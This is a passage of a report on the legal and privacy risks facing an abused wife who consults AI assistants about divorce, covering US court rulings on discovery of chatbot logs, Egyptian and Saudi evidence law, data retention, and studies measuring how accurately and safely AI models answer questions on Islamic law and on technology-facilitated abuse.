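
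### When he can open her phone

*AI's Next Safety Test* (D'Rosario, 2025) describes someone under coercive control who asks an assistant how to leave safely and then finds the exchange in a sidebar, where anyone who shares the device can open it. Her husband may know her passcode or demand that she unlock the phone. He may not need the phone, because an assistant usually shows the same history on every device where she has signed in, such as an old laptop. If her phone number is in his name, he may be able to get a replacement SIM card and use it to reset her password. The wife in the Abu Dhabi Instagram case suspected her husband of something similar.

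Monitoring software is harder to deal with. Some programs copy the screen or record what she types, so her husband can read a question before she can delete it. Temporary chats and private browser windows don't prevent this.

The best protection is a device he has never handled and an account he doesn't know about. A friend's phone may be enough for a few questions. A work account keeps the conversation away from him, but her employer may be able to read it, as The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* explains. On her own phone, she can check which other devices can access her account and turn off notification previews on the lock screen.

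Some of these steps can alert him. A husband who reads her phone every evening will notice a new passcode, and if she removes monitoring software, his reports will stop arriving. If she suspects he is watching the phone, she should first use another device to contact an advocate, and keep using the phone for ordinary things until she has a plan.

The privacy offences that make it risky for her to search his phone may also apply when he searches hers. But a prosecution would come after he had read her plan, so she can't rely on the law to keep her phone private.

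### When his lawyer asks for the chats

In an American civil case, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Two protections could keep a chat out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, so that one side can't simply take the other's preparation.

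What a woman tells an AI assistant may not be legally protected. Vyas (2026) points out in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* that ChatGPT has no lawyer's duty of confidentiality, and that it is unclear whether people without lawyers get the same protection for their opinions about a case as lawyers do. Several American judges ruled on chats with AI assistants for the first time in 2026.

#### Heppner

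Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, knew he was the target of a fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but without any suggestion from them he used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors read the documents Heppner had created with Claude. He held that they were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner had also not acted on his lawyers' instructions, although Rakoff called this point a closer one. Giving the documents to his lawyers later did not make them privileged. Rakoff added that Heppner had also given up the privilege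 over any privileged information from his lawyers that he had typed into Claude.

Rakoff also rejected the work-product argument. He held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and that these documents were Heppner's own work and did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

#### Warner and Morgan

On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan protected the chats of Sohyon Warner, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), he refused the employer's request for all documents and information about her use of AI in the case. He ruled that the request came too late and that the material was of little or no relevance. He also ruled that it was work product, and that Warner had not given up that protection by using ChatGPT. Work product loses its protection only if it goes to an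 opponent or is likely to reach one, and Patti reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons".

The same order required Warner to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. A wife who claims psychological harm in an American court could likewise keep her chats private and still have to disclose her medical records.

In March, Colorado Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell ruled the same way in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026) for Archie Morgan, who was also suing a former employer without a lawyer. She noted that courts had already protected the diaries and notebooks of people preparing their own cases. She did not accept that people give up all privacy by sending information through a company's computers, because then everyone with a Gmail account would have done so. She added that chatbots encourage people to confide in them. Morgan still had to name any AI tool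 he had used with his employer's confidential documents.

#### Texas and New York

The next two rulings came in business disputes. In Texas, Judge Grant Dorfman privately read the ChatGPT conversations of Kris Tate, who ran a company that was suing another. The National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) reports that he protected most of them from disclosure on 3 June, because the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party". He ordered the company to produce a few pages that were not work product. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the company also had to disclose which case documents it had shared with ChatGPT.

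A day later, in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), New York Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed (cancelled) a subpoena served on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The plaintiffs wanted the prompts, uploads and replies that John Recchio, who was defending himself, had used to prepare his filings, and any chats that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. The protection Fischer applied covers material prepared solely for litigation, but it doesn't apply if the other side shows a substantial need and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. A court may still order OpenAI to produce the records later. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they would appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

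The word "solely" could be a problem for a woman like Samar, because a frightened wife is less likely than a man in a business dispute to keep a separate chat for her court papers. She may discuss the petition, her daughter's nightmares and whether she is to blame for any of it in the same conversation.

### Why the judges disagreed

The law firm Jones Walker treats *Heppner* as an outlier that depends on its facts. Lee, Ryan and colleagues write in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (2026) that all four civil decisions distinguish *Heppner* because he was a criminal defendant who had used the tool without telling his lawyers. That explanation doesn't fit all four decisions. Patti signed his order a week before Rakoff published his reasons, and it doesn't mention *Heppner*. The plaintiff in Texas had lawyers, much as Heppner did, and Foley & Lardner reports that Dorfman rejected Rakoff's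 reasoning outright.

The judges disagree about whom the work-product doctrine protects. Rakoff thinks it protects lawyers' thinking, so it doesn't cover a client who works alone. The federal rule for civil cases, like the Texas rule, refers to material prepared by or for a party, which would naturally include a woman's own notes. *Heppner* was a criminal case, but Rakoff also disagreed with an earlier civil ruling that had protected a party's own material, so his view could affect civil cases too.

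They also disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot is like telling a third party, as Rakoff holds, or using a tool, as Patti does. An article published by the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, sides with Rakoff on privilege, while Bloomberg Law's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* describes the question as unsettled. The question matters less for work product than for privilege, because telling an outsider generally ends privilege but ends work-product protection only if the outsider is an opponent or likely to pass the material to one. A chat that lacks privilege can therefore still be protected from disclosure to the other side.

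Hiring a lawyer could leave a woman with less protection for her chats. Warner and Morgan had no lawyers, and Dominguez Braswell relied partly on the fact that people without lawyers have to act as both client and advocate. A wife who asks an assistant to explain her lawyer's advice is closer to Heppner's position. Dentons' *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* describes a hypothetical mother who does this before a custody hearing and probably loses the confidentiality of the advice she pasted in. Dentons, which as a law firm has an interest in saying so, recommends asking a lawyer before using AI for anything to do with the case. Even for a woman who doesn't follow that recommendation, never pasting in a lawyer's advice is a sensible rule.

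*In initial rulings, US federal courts split* (Schwinger, 2026) notes that neither judge in the February rulings decided what happens if a lawyer tells the client to use the tool, or if the tool's terms keep conversations confidential. *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You To Stop Using ChatGPT*, a Mondaq article by North Carolina family lawyers, says that paying for a personal subscription doesn't automatically solve the problem.

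None of the five disputes was a divorce, and in a divorce the test for losing work-product protection could work against the wife. A husband can often pick up his wife's phone, which an employer can't normally do with a former employee's. If she leaves a conversation open on the family tablet, his lawyer could argue that she put it where her opponent was likely to find it.

### What a court in Cairo or Riyadh could demand

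These rulings don't bind a judge in Egypt or Saudi Arabia. They don't even bind most other American judges, since all five came from trial-level courts.

Egypt has no general equivalent of American discovery. Under Article 20 of its Law of Evidence (No. 25 of 1968), one party can ask the court to make the other produce a relevant document in three situations:

- a law entitles him to demand it
- the document is common to both of them, such as a contract that sets out their mutual obligations
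- the other party has relied on it in the case

He also has to describe the document and give reasons for believing she has it. A conversation Samar had alone with an assistant doesn't seem to fit any of the three. But if she tells the court that her timeline comes from her chats, he can argue that she has relied on them. It is safer for her to write the log herself and never cite the assistant.

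Saudi Arabia's Law of Evidence of 2021 appears to take a similar approach to documents in family cases, and it has its own rules for digital evidence. It is unclear whether a Saudi or Egyptian court has yet had to decide whether a wife must hand over an AI chat. A lawyer in either country would have to work from the general rules.

The greater danger in both countries is therefore a chat the husband already has. He doesn't need a court order to photograph her screen. She could object that he obtained the picture illegally, but a family judge may still consider what it shows. If he also makes a criminal complaint against her, the police or a prosecutor may be able to examine her phone, even though he has no right to demand access himself.

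He could also try to get the company's copy of the chats. American law lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign case. A husband in Giza is unlikely to hire American lawyers for this, but a rich man in Riyadh might. An American judge would then have to decide whether the wife's chats have any protection, so the 2026 rulings would matter in her case.

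### The company and the state

For *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) searched American public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. This is a minimum, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they obtain. In many of the cases, the logs came from the user's own device.

Governments also ask companies for user data. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and most women who ask about divorce will never be the subject of such a request. The risk is higher for a woman whose husband has influence with the police, or who writes about something that is a crime where she lives. If she tells an assistant that she copied her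 husband's messages while he slept, she creates a written admission of something UAE courts have punished wives for doing.

Police often get access to a phone by asking its owner. A student in Missouri let officers search his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had smashed up some cars. Americans can generally refuse a search unless the police have a warrant. The rule may differ in other countries, so a woman elsewhere needs to know her own country's rule before an officer asks.

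Companies also report some users to the police without being asked. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger, and its staff tell the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. This can protect women. In Florida, OpenAI reported a man who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and he later pleaded guilty to charges over his messages. But a wife could also be reported for typing in anger that she is going to kill her husband, which is a reason not to do so.

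A conversation can even become part of a lawsuit that has nothing to do with its writer. News organisations and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over copyright, and they asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In January, a judge upheld the order to hand them over, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI calls the demand an invasion of its users' privacy. Removing names helps, but a woman may still be identifiable from other details, such as being a pharmacist in a small town who has twins and is married to a police officer.

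#### What "temporary" means

OpenAI keeps conversations on a personal account until the user deletes them. The Washington Post reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say they usually remove deleted conversations from their own systems within 30 days. OpenAI's temporary chats also disappear within 30 days, and Anthropic offers similar "incognito" chats. OpenAI may keep even temporary chats longer if the law requires it or if it has banned the account for breaking its rules.

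If Samar has a temporary chat on 1 March, it won't appear in her history, but OpenAI may still have it on 25 March. A court order that arrives on the 20th could stop OpenAI from deleting it. This happened on a huge scale in May 2025, when a judge in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order remained in force until September, and users who had deleted a chat in June could not opt out.

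A temporary chat is still worth using, mainly because it leaves nothing in the sidebar for her husband to find. It doesn't remove a screenshot she took, a reply she copied into her notes or anything that monitoring software recorded. Companies change their terms, so she should check the current ones from a safe device.

### Why she should be careful about deleting

In the United States, a person who can reasonably foresee a lawsuit has to preserve evidence relevant to it. If they destroy that evidence, a court can penalise them, for example by making them pay the other side's costs or by assuming the lost material was unfavourable to them.

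Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a tyre salesman in Michigan whose former employer was suing him. His lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices to show that he had nothing to hide. The search turned up a conversation in which he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still recover, even under a subpoena, an email he had deleted a year before. The employer argued that he had tampered with evidence. In August the judge awarded the employer legal fees for the extra work he had caused, and called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had deliberately held back information. A wife who asks an assistant how to permanently delete something could leave the same kind of record.

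Egyptian law has a different penalty. If a party doesn't produce a document the court has ordered her to produce, the judge can treat the other side's copy as accurate or, if the other side has no copy, accept their description of the document. A wife who has deleted a conversation may then be unable to show that her husband's screenshot leaves out half of it.

A woman who has started an incident log can hardly claim that she didn't foresee a court case. From then on, she should not delete anything relevant to what happened in the marriage, including messages in which she insulted her husband.

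She has no duty to write her plans down, and asking a lawyer a question in person instead of typing it destroys no records. Using a temporary chat is an ordinary choice if she is only asking how divorce works, but once a case is under way, an American judge might ask why she discussed the facts in a chat that is deleted automatically.

These rules can conflict with her safety. If her husband checks her phone every night, a saved conversation about leaving him could get her hurt. If she has time, she can send a complete copy to her lawyer or to an account he can't reach before deleting it from the phone. The lawyer can note when she did this and why. If she has no time, her safety matters more than the record, and she should tell her lawyer afterwards what she deleted.

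### Quick exits and opt-in history

Better design could remove some of these choices. D'Rosario, writing for the Australian think tank Per Capita, wants assistants to have a quick-exit button that would immediately switch to a neutral page, such as a weather forecast, and clear all traces of the session. He would also have assistants save sensitive conversations only if the user asks. Finally, he proposes that companies train their systems to recognise conversations about abuse and hide them automatically, much as they already direct people in distress to helplines.

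Opt-in history is the strongest of these ideas because it would protect a woman even if she had never thought about how her chats are stored. D'Rosario overstates the problem when he writes that users can't opt out of automatic storage, since temporary chats let them keep a conversation out of their history. But a woman has to know about temporary chats and choose one before she types her first question.

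A quick-exit button is useful when her husband walks into the room, and domestic violence websites commonly have one. That doesn't show how well it protects people, and it can't do everything D'Rosario wants, because a website can't wipe the rest of the browser's history or stop monitoring software. If the button also deleted the conversation from the company's systems, one tap could destroy an account of last night's beating that she meant to keep. It would be safer for the button to clear only the screen and for permanent deletion to be a separate choice.

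Automatic hiding is riskier. To hide a conversation about abuse, the company's software must first label it as one, and the label is itself a sensitive record. The software will also make mistakes, and if it misses a conversation that a woman expected it to hide, she may be in more danger than if she had never relied on it. A conversation that vanishes without explanation could make a suspicious husband ask what she is hiding.

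### What an assistant can honestly tell her

An assistant can't promise Samar that nobody else will read their conversation, because it can't tell whether her husband has installed monitoring software and has no control over what a court can require of the company that runs it. Even in the American cases where judges protected the chats, the user had to argue for that protection in court after writing them.

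Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for conversations with AI to have the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. This would help her against an opposing lawyer, but it wouldn't stop her husband from reading her phone. The protection would also suit OpenAI, which has been resisting demands for its logs. The main argument against it comes from Rakoff, who says that privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as the one with a lawyer who has duties to the client and is subject to discipline.

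The assistant can warn her early, before she has written much that could be used against her. If her first question suggests that she is afraid of her husband, the reply should begin by mentioning that the conversation may stay on her device and asking whether anyone else can see it. One or two sentences are enough, and a long warning could frighten her away from information she needs and would look alarming to anyone who glanced at the screen.

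An assistant can also avoid asking for details it doesn't need. To explain how a wife proves harm in Egypt, it needs the country, the general kind of harm and what evidence exists. It doesn't need her name, her daughter's school or the day she plans to leave. "A woman in Egypt has a hospital report and one eyewitness to a beating. What else would help her?" gets the same answer as the full story. The general version reveals less if the company's records leak or a court orders their disclosure. It offers little protection if her husband finds it on her phone, because he'll know it is about her, but he won't learn where she is going.

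For anything that does depend on such details, the assistant should direct her to a lawyer. Egypt's Law of Evidence forbids lawyers and doctors to reveal what they learn through their work, unless someone confides in them in order to commit a crime. This rule probably doesn't cover the company behind a chatbot. An advocate at a women's organisation can help her plan a safe departure, but may not be able to keep everything secret in countries such as the UAE, where there is a duty to report domestic violence. Before she tells her story, she should ask the advocate what they would have to report.

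## How well AI assistants handle such questions

None of the studies below tested how well an assistant could help a wife prepare a fault-based divorce. Some tested assistants on classical Islamic law, and others on questions from people whose partners abuse them. Samar's question about her hospital report and her one eyewitness involves both subjects and also depends on current Egyptian law, so these tests can only suggest how well an assistant would answer it.

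The closest thing to a test of national law is MizanQA, a set of about 1,700 multiple-choice questions from Moroccan legal exams. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of recall more than of reasoning. MizanQA covers Moroccan law in general, so presumably only some of the questions concern divorce. Multiple-choice questions are also easier for a model than a real conversation, because they include the right answer among the options. *IslamicLegalBench* compares four benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models), including its own, and none of them covers the statutes of Egypt, Saudi Arabia or Pakistan. The comparison is not a complete survey, so a test that covers them may exist.

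### What models know of classical doctrine

IslamicLegalBench has 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts, which span seven schools and about 1,200 years. Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025 on them. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65 percent correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came within a few points. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse. DeepSeek R1 reached 54 percent, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick just under 50, GPT-OSS-120B 36, and the small Llama 3.1 8B 31.

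The paper counted about 21 percent of GPT-5's answers as hallucinations, a term it uses broadly for any wrong answer and any partly correct one that contains an invented detail. Some models got fewer than half the questions right but declined to answer less than 1 percent of the time, so a user would have had little warning that these models were unreliable.

The overall scores are a poor guide to the quality of legal advice, because about half of the questions are about a book's author, school or century, or whether it discusses a given concept. The scores on particular tasks are more useful. On questions about the conditions a text sets, such as those for a valid contract, the best model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) was right 56 percent of the time and GPT-5 less than half the time. On questions about the effect of articles in legal codes such as the Ottoman Mejelle, the best score was 60 percent.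 GPT-5 scored 83 percent on questions about the reason behind a rule, so an assistant could explain persuasively why jurists require witnesses and still tell a wife the wrong number. The sets are small, with 34 questions on conditions and 63 on reasons, but the difference is large.

The benchmark also includes 51 questions with a false assumption built in. In one, the false assumption is that a marriage contract needs four male witnesses, and the question is what happens if only three attend. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40 percent of these false assumptions, and the worst accepted 86 percent. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised the acceptance rate by about 3.5 points and did little for accuracy. According to the paper's text, two models gained more than a point in accuracy, but its results show four.

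This weakness matters because a wife has often learned the law from relatives or an old web page. She might ask, "Since my husband has to agree to khul', how do I persuade him?" An assistant that accepts her assumption will help her bargain for consent that Egyptian law has not required since 2000.

#### Schools and languages

In *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues tested whether AI models can answer according to a named school of Islamic law. They took 120 questions from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law, mostly about worship but with some on marriage and divorce, and asked for each Sunni school's answer in Arabic and in English. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four smaller models, Fanar, Allam, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2. All six gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic than in English. GPT-4o, the most accurate, fell from 46 percent in English to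 28 percent in Arabic.

GPT-4o gave fewer correct answers in Arabic, but most of the drop came from answers that became partly correct, and the share that was completely wrong rose only from 17 to 19 percent. Human graders agreed less often on the Arabic answers, so the grading may explain some of the gap. A partly correct answer can still do harm if, for example, it tells a wife that she needs witnesses but leaves out that her mother cannot be one.

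In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56 percent of Hanafi rulings and 37 percent of Maliki ones. In Arabic the two scores were much closer, at 30 and 26 percent. Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did better on Hanafi rulings because the web has more Hanafi material. The gap matters to a wife seeking divorce for harm, because modern codes adopted this ground from Maliki law. An assistant that relied on majority Hanafi doctrine would tell her that a judge can't end her marriage for cruelty.

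The researchers also told the three best models to answer "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. In English, GPT-4o never did and got about 45 percent of the questions wrong. In Arabic, Gemini declined to answer 90 percent of the questions and made almost no mistakes. Neither result is much use to a woman without a lawyer, who needs both correct answers and a warning when the assistant is likely to be wrong.

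#### Inheritance

The highest scores come from inheritance law, which gives each relative a fixed fraction of the estate. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports results on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, each with six options. OpenAI's o3 answered 93.4 percent correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90.6 percent and GPT-4.5 74 percent. Llama 3 70B, Fanar, Mistral Saba and ALLaM all scored below 50 percent. The last three specialise in Arabic, so training on Arabic texts did not guarantee a good result, though these models were also small.

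Both models that scored above 90 percent work through a problem in steps before they answer. GPT-4.5 does not, and its score fell from 87 percent on the easier half of the questions to 61 percent on the harder half, while o3's score barely dropped. Gemini may have had a slight advantage, because the researchers used a related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn religious rulings into multiple-choice questions before experts reviewed them.

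The weaker models made mistakes that could cost users money. One question was about a widow's share of an estate of 24,000 when her husband also leaves a daughter, his mother and a sister. ALLaM gave the right fraction, one eighth, but calculated the amount as 6,000 instead of 3,000. Llama supported another wrong answer with a verse that is not in the Qur'an.

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these three studies, and current ones may well do better. The inheritance results suggest that the gains will be largest on problems with fixed rules and a single answer, and smaller on questions of judgment, such as whether a husband's insults make married life impossible for a woman like his wife.

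### Why a good score does not carry over to a statute

Modern codes combine rules from different schools, so a model can describe each school's rules correctly and still give the wrong answer. Egypt, for example, takes the ground for divorce from the Maliki school and the rules of evidence from the Hanafi school. An assistant that applied only Maliki rules would tell Samar that testimony about her husband's reputation could help her, although Egyptian courts have excluded such testimony. One that applied only Hanafi rules would tell her that she has no claim.

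Statutes also change, unlike a twelfth-century manual, and a model learns only from text written before its training ended. More has usually been written about an old law than about its replacement. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had nearly twenty years of judgments and commentary on the family law it replaced in 2025. A web page with a recent date can still describe the old law, as Elhais's 2026 case summary shows. The training data of an assistant with a September 2026 cutoff would not include Pakistan's new rule that a wife can keep her dower if she proves discord.

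The benchmarks also give the model information that a real user may not have. For questions that need context, IslamicLegalBench supplies details such as the book, author and legal school. A woman asking about her marriage may not know which law applies to her. In Iraq that depends on whether the couple chose the Ja'fari code, and in the UAE on their religion.

Some of what decides a case is not in any statute. Samar cannot learn from Egyptian law how much Cairo judges valued an eyewitness, and the Ben Arous judge's preference for other courts' judgments is not written in Tunisian law. An assistant can learn such things only from research on how courts behave, and many countries have very little of that research.

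Elmahjub and colleagues tested the models without web search, so the scores may understate the performance of an assistant that can look up the current statute. They also summarise an earlier study of American legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65 percent of questions and hallucinated on 17 percent, while GPT-4 alone was accurate on 49 percent and hallucinated on 43 percent. Westlaw's tool hallucinated less than GPT-4 but was accurate on only 42 percent. Retrieval reduced hallucinations but did not make the answers dependable, even though these companies have large, well-organised collections of American law. For a Pakistani wife, a search might turn up the headline that she does not lose her dower by seeking khula, and she could lose the dower if the assistant repeated this and she relied on it.

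### When sound advice is dangerous

A wife may be in more danger if her husband finds out she is collecting evidence than if she gets an article number wrong. Researchers have directly studied this problem in technology-facilitated abuse, in which someone uses phones, accounts or trackers to control a partner. Their questions are about devices rather than divorce, but an assistant helping with a divorce also has to consider that the husband may see the conversation.

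*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) put questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora to four chatbots. Two were general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two, Ruth and Aimee, were built for people with abusive partners. Experts, including two trained in supporting survivors, rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and found a fault in 86 percent. The share rated unsafe ranged from 54 percent for GPT-4o to 74 percent for Aimee, so the specialised chatbots were no safer than the general ones.

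The most common safety fault was a missing warning. In 88 cases, the answer failed to tell the user to avoid alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and in 80 it failed to explain that a change could make him more violent. The general models had instructions to put the victim's safety first, so a woman who types only her question might get a worse answer.

Much of the advice would have been reasonable for someone whose attacker was a stranger. The models recommended securing the home Wi-Fi when the user lived with the abuser, and changing passwords when the couple shared the accounts. They suggested a VPN, which hides a user's location on the internet, when the problem was spyware already on the phone. All four models also answered some questions that seemed to come from abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two-thirds of these, so an abusive husband can get help from the same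 assistant as his wife.

#### What newer models did

*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two support chatbots, Ruth and HopeChat. In September 2025, the researchers entered 50 questions from Reddit posts by stalking victims into the free web versions. Of the 250 answers, 19.6 percent contained advice that could increase the danger or destroy evidence. Only 16.8 percent covered everything essential in the researchers' reference answers.

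This doesn't show that the newer models are three times as safe as those Prakash and colleagues tested, because the two studies used different questions and criteria. Prakash and colleagues often marked an answer unsafe because it left out a warning, while Tabassum and colleagues looked for harmful recommendations. When Tabassum and colleagues separately assessed whether the advice took account of risks such as escalation, every system sometimes failed. Ruth failed most often, in 44 percent of its answers.

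One of the damaging answers is especially relevant to a wife who needs proof. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth recommended unblocking an abusive contact on Facebook to recover old messages, without discussing the risks of renewed contact. Samar might want those messages for her incident log, but if she unblocked her husband, he could start writing to her again and might guess why she had done it. Ruth also suggested that a user could unblock someone and immediately block him again, although Facebook makes people wait 48 hours before reblocking the same person.

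Assistants are not obviously worse than Google or Reddit. Damaging guidance appeared in 17.3 percent of the Google results that addressed the victim's question and in 13.3 percent of the relevant Reddit discussions. The general models were more likely than either to explain exactly what to do. Clear instructions help if the advice is good, but they also make a dangerous plan easier to carry out. HopeChat gave no substantive technical guidance in more than half of its answers, which avoided some of the danger but left the user with little she could act on.

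NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, by the group behind the Prakash study, proposes a better test than accuracy alone: "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" For a divorce, this means considering the effects at home as well as in court. If a woman texts her husband asking him to admit that he hit her, she might get excellent evidence, or he might realize that she is building a case.

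### What users can and can't judge

Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate the answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. Aimee received the highest average rating for confidence and the lowest for difficulty, although the experts had judged its answers unsafe more often than any other model's. Participants did not rate the 22 answers that the experts considered faultless significantly better than the others, but with so few of these answers, the study could easily have missed a difference.

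The participants noticed risks that an expert might have missed. Comments about the danger of escalation came up 72 times, and complaints that an answer was overwhelming 71 times. Ruth had replied to one frightened user with 692 words. One participant rejected a suggestion to get her own phone plan because her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she needed it. A woman can therefore judge what her husband would notice much better than an assistant can. But she is poorly placed to judge whether an article of law is still in force or whether a second eyewitness is essential, and a clear, confident answer gives her no reason to check.

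Two European studies examined chatbots as a first source of support. *Empathy, bias, and data responsibility* (2025), from the University of Deusto in Spain, compares GPT-4 in ChatGPT, the small open model Llama 3.2 3B, and AinoAid, a chatbot built for people experiencing domestic violence. The researchers used interviews with 30 survivors to write 16 questions for different stages of an abusive relationship. ChatGPT gave the most empathetic replies and named local Spanish services without being told the user's location. Llama often named American services instead.

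None of the three chatbots mentioned privacy or safety precautions unless the question raised them. The women interviewed were very worried about privacy and safety, and some did not want such a chatbot on WhatsApp because a partner might control the phone. The women also wanted step-by-step guidance on their legal rights. The study can't show how well ChatGPT or Llama would have provided it, because they were instructed not to give specific legal advice.

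AinoAid users choose a country and then a language before they start, and the answers come from material that experts have written for that country. This is a sensible safeguard against Llama's mistake. But AinoAid covers only Austria, Finland, Germany, Spain and the French island of Réunion, so it has no material on the family codes a Muslim wife in Cairo or Lahore would need.

*From needs assessment to usability testing* (2025) reports interviews with 80 survivors in five European countries and a survey of 669 users of the AinoAid chatbot in Germany. Users rated the chatbot positively overall, and highest for how safe it felt, but asked for more empathy, more personalized information and direct links to services. The study, by people who helped develop the chatbot, concludes that it is safe and effective, but the survey shows only that users felt safe and mostly liked it. The survey did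 not measure whether the legal information was accurate or what happened to users who acted on it.

### The errors to expect

The likely errors in a conversation about fault-based divorce follow from these results and from the way family law varies:

| Likely error | Example | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong country | A woman in Cairo asks in Arabic, and the assistant gives her Jordan's rule on testimony by repute. | She brings witnesses to a rumour, and the court excludes them. |
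| Repealed article | The assistant cites the UAE's 2005 law to a Muslim wife. | Her petition relies on articles that no longer apply. |
| Khul' as the default | She asks for the quickest way out and hears only about khul'. | She returns her mahr and gives up money she could have claimed. |
| False assumption accepted | She believes that her husband must agree to khul', and the assistant helps her negotiate. | She offers him more than the law requires. |
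| Invented authority | The assistant supports her claim with a ruling or verse that does not exist. | His lawyer uses it to attack the rest of her petition. |
| Advice that alerts him | The assistant suggests a new passcode, or a message asking him to confess. | He learns that she is preparing a case. |

The strongest evidence is that AI assistants sometimes give advice that could alert the husband. Two independent teams tested eight systems between them, and every system gave some answers that overlooked this kind of danger. In tests of Islamic law, models also accepted false assumptions and invented authorities. There is less evidence that models apply the wrong country's law, and most of it comes from one small model. The risk of this mistake is probably greater in Arabic, since a question in Arabic could come from any of about twenty countries with different family laws.

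AI assistants may recommend khul' too readily, though no study in this report tested this. The error seems likely because khul' is easy to explain and needs little or no proof. It has also become the usual judicial divorce for Egyptian wives, so much of a model's training text about wives seeking divorce probably concerns it. The mistake would be hard to spot because khul' is the right advice for some women.

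#### What an incomplete answer could cost

Suppose a Pakistani wife has received a dower of 10 tolas of gold (about 117 grams). Her husband humiliates her at home, and nobody else has seen it. She asks an AI assistant how to end the marriage. It explains that she can ask for khula without proving cruelty and drafts a petition. The court grants the divorce and orders her to return the gold.

A reviewer who checked the assistant's answer only for false statements would have found nothing wrong with it, but the answer left out the claim that could have let her keep her dower. She could have sued for cruelty and relied on discord, available since October 2026, as a fallback. If she had failed to prove either, she could still have chosen khula. If her chance of proving one of them was 40 percent, the omission cost her about 47 grams of gold on average (0.4 × 117), minus the extra cost of a longer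 case.

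## What an assistant should do when asked

People who agree about what the law requires can still disagree about whether an assistant should criticise that law, whether the assistant may answer a religious question, and how far it should help a wife accuse a husband who is not there to reply.

### The law the judge will apply

A wife needs to know how her own court works, including any rules that she or the assistant's developer finds offensive. Egypt's traditional rule on witnesses treats two women as equal to one man. Suppose an assistant leaves this rule out because it is discriminatory, and a woman in Cairo brings her sister and a female neighbour, who both saw her husband hit her. The judge could find the harm unproven, and she would still be married. If she had known the rule, she could have looked for a man who had heard her husband insult her.

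However, a calm description of an unequal rule can make it look settled. Before the Supreme Court stopped Pakistani judges from imposing khula, an assistant that presented the practice as the law might have discouraged wives from appealing. The courts' vocabulary raises a similar problem, because an assistant might copy a phrase like "disobedient wife" from a husband's court papers. Oxford Human Rights Hub reports that Supreme Court Justice Ayesha Malik, who wrote the judgment in Seema Hanif Khan's case, rejected such expressions as inconsistent with the constitution's guarantees of dignity.

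The assistant should describe the law exactly, distinguishing between the statute, what trial judges usually do, and what a higher court has ruled. It should also make clear whose rule it is describing. For example, it should say "Egyptian courts have traditionally asked for two men, or one man and two women" rather than "a woman's word counts for half", which presents the court's rule as a fact about women. A wife in Egypt still has to know the word *nashiz* (disobedient), but the assistant can explain it as the court's term.

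### Whether to mention that the law is unequal

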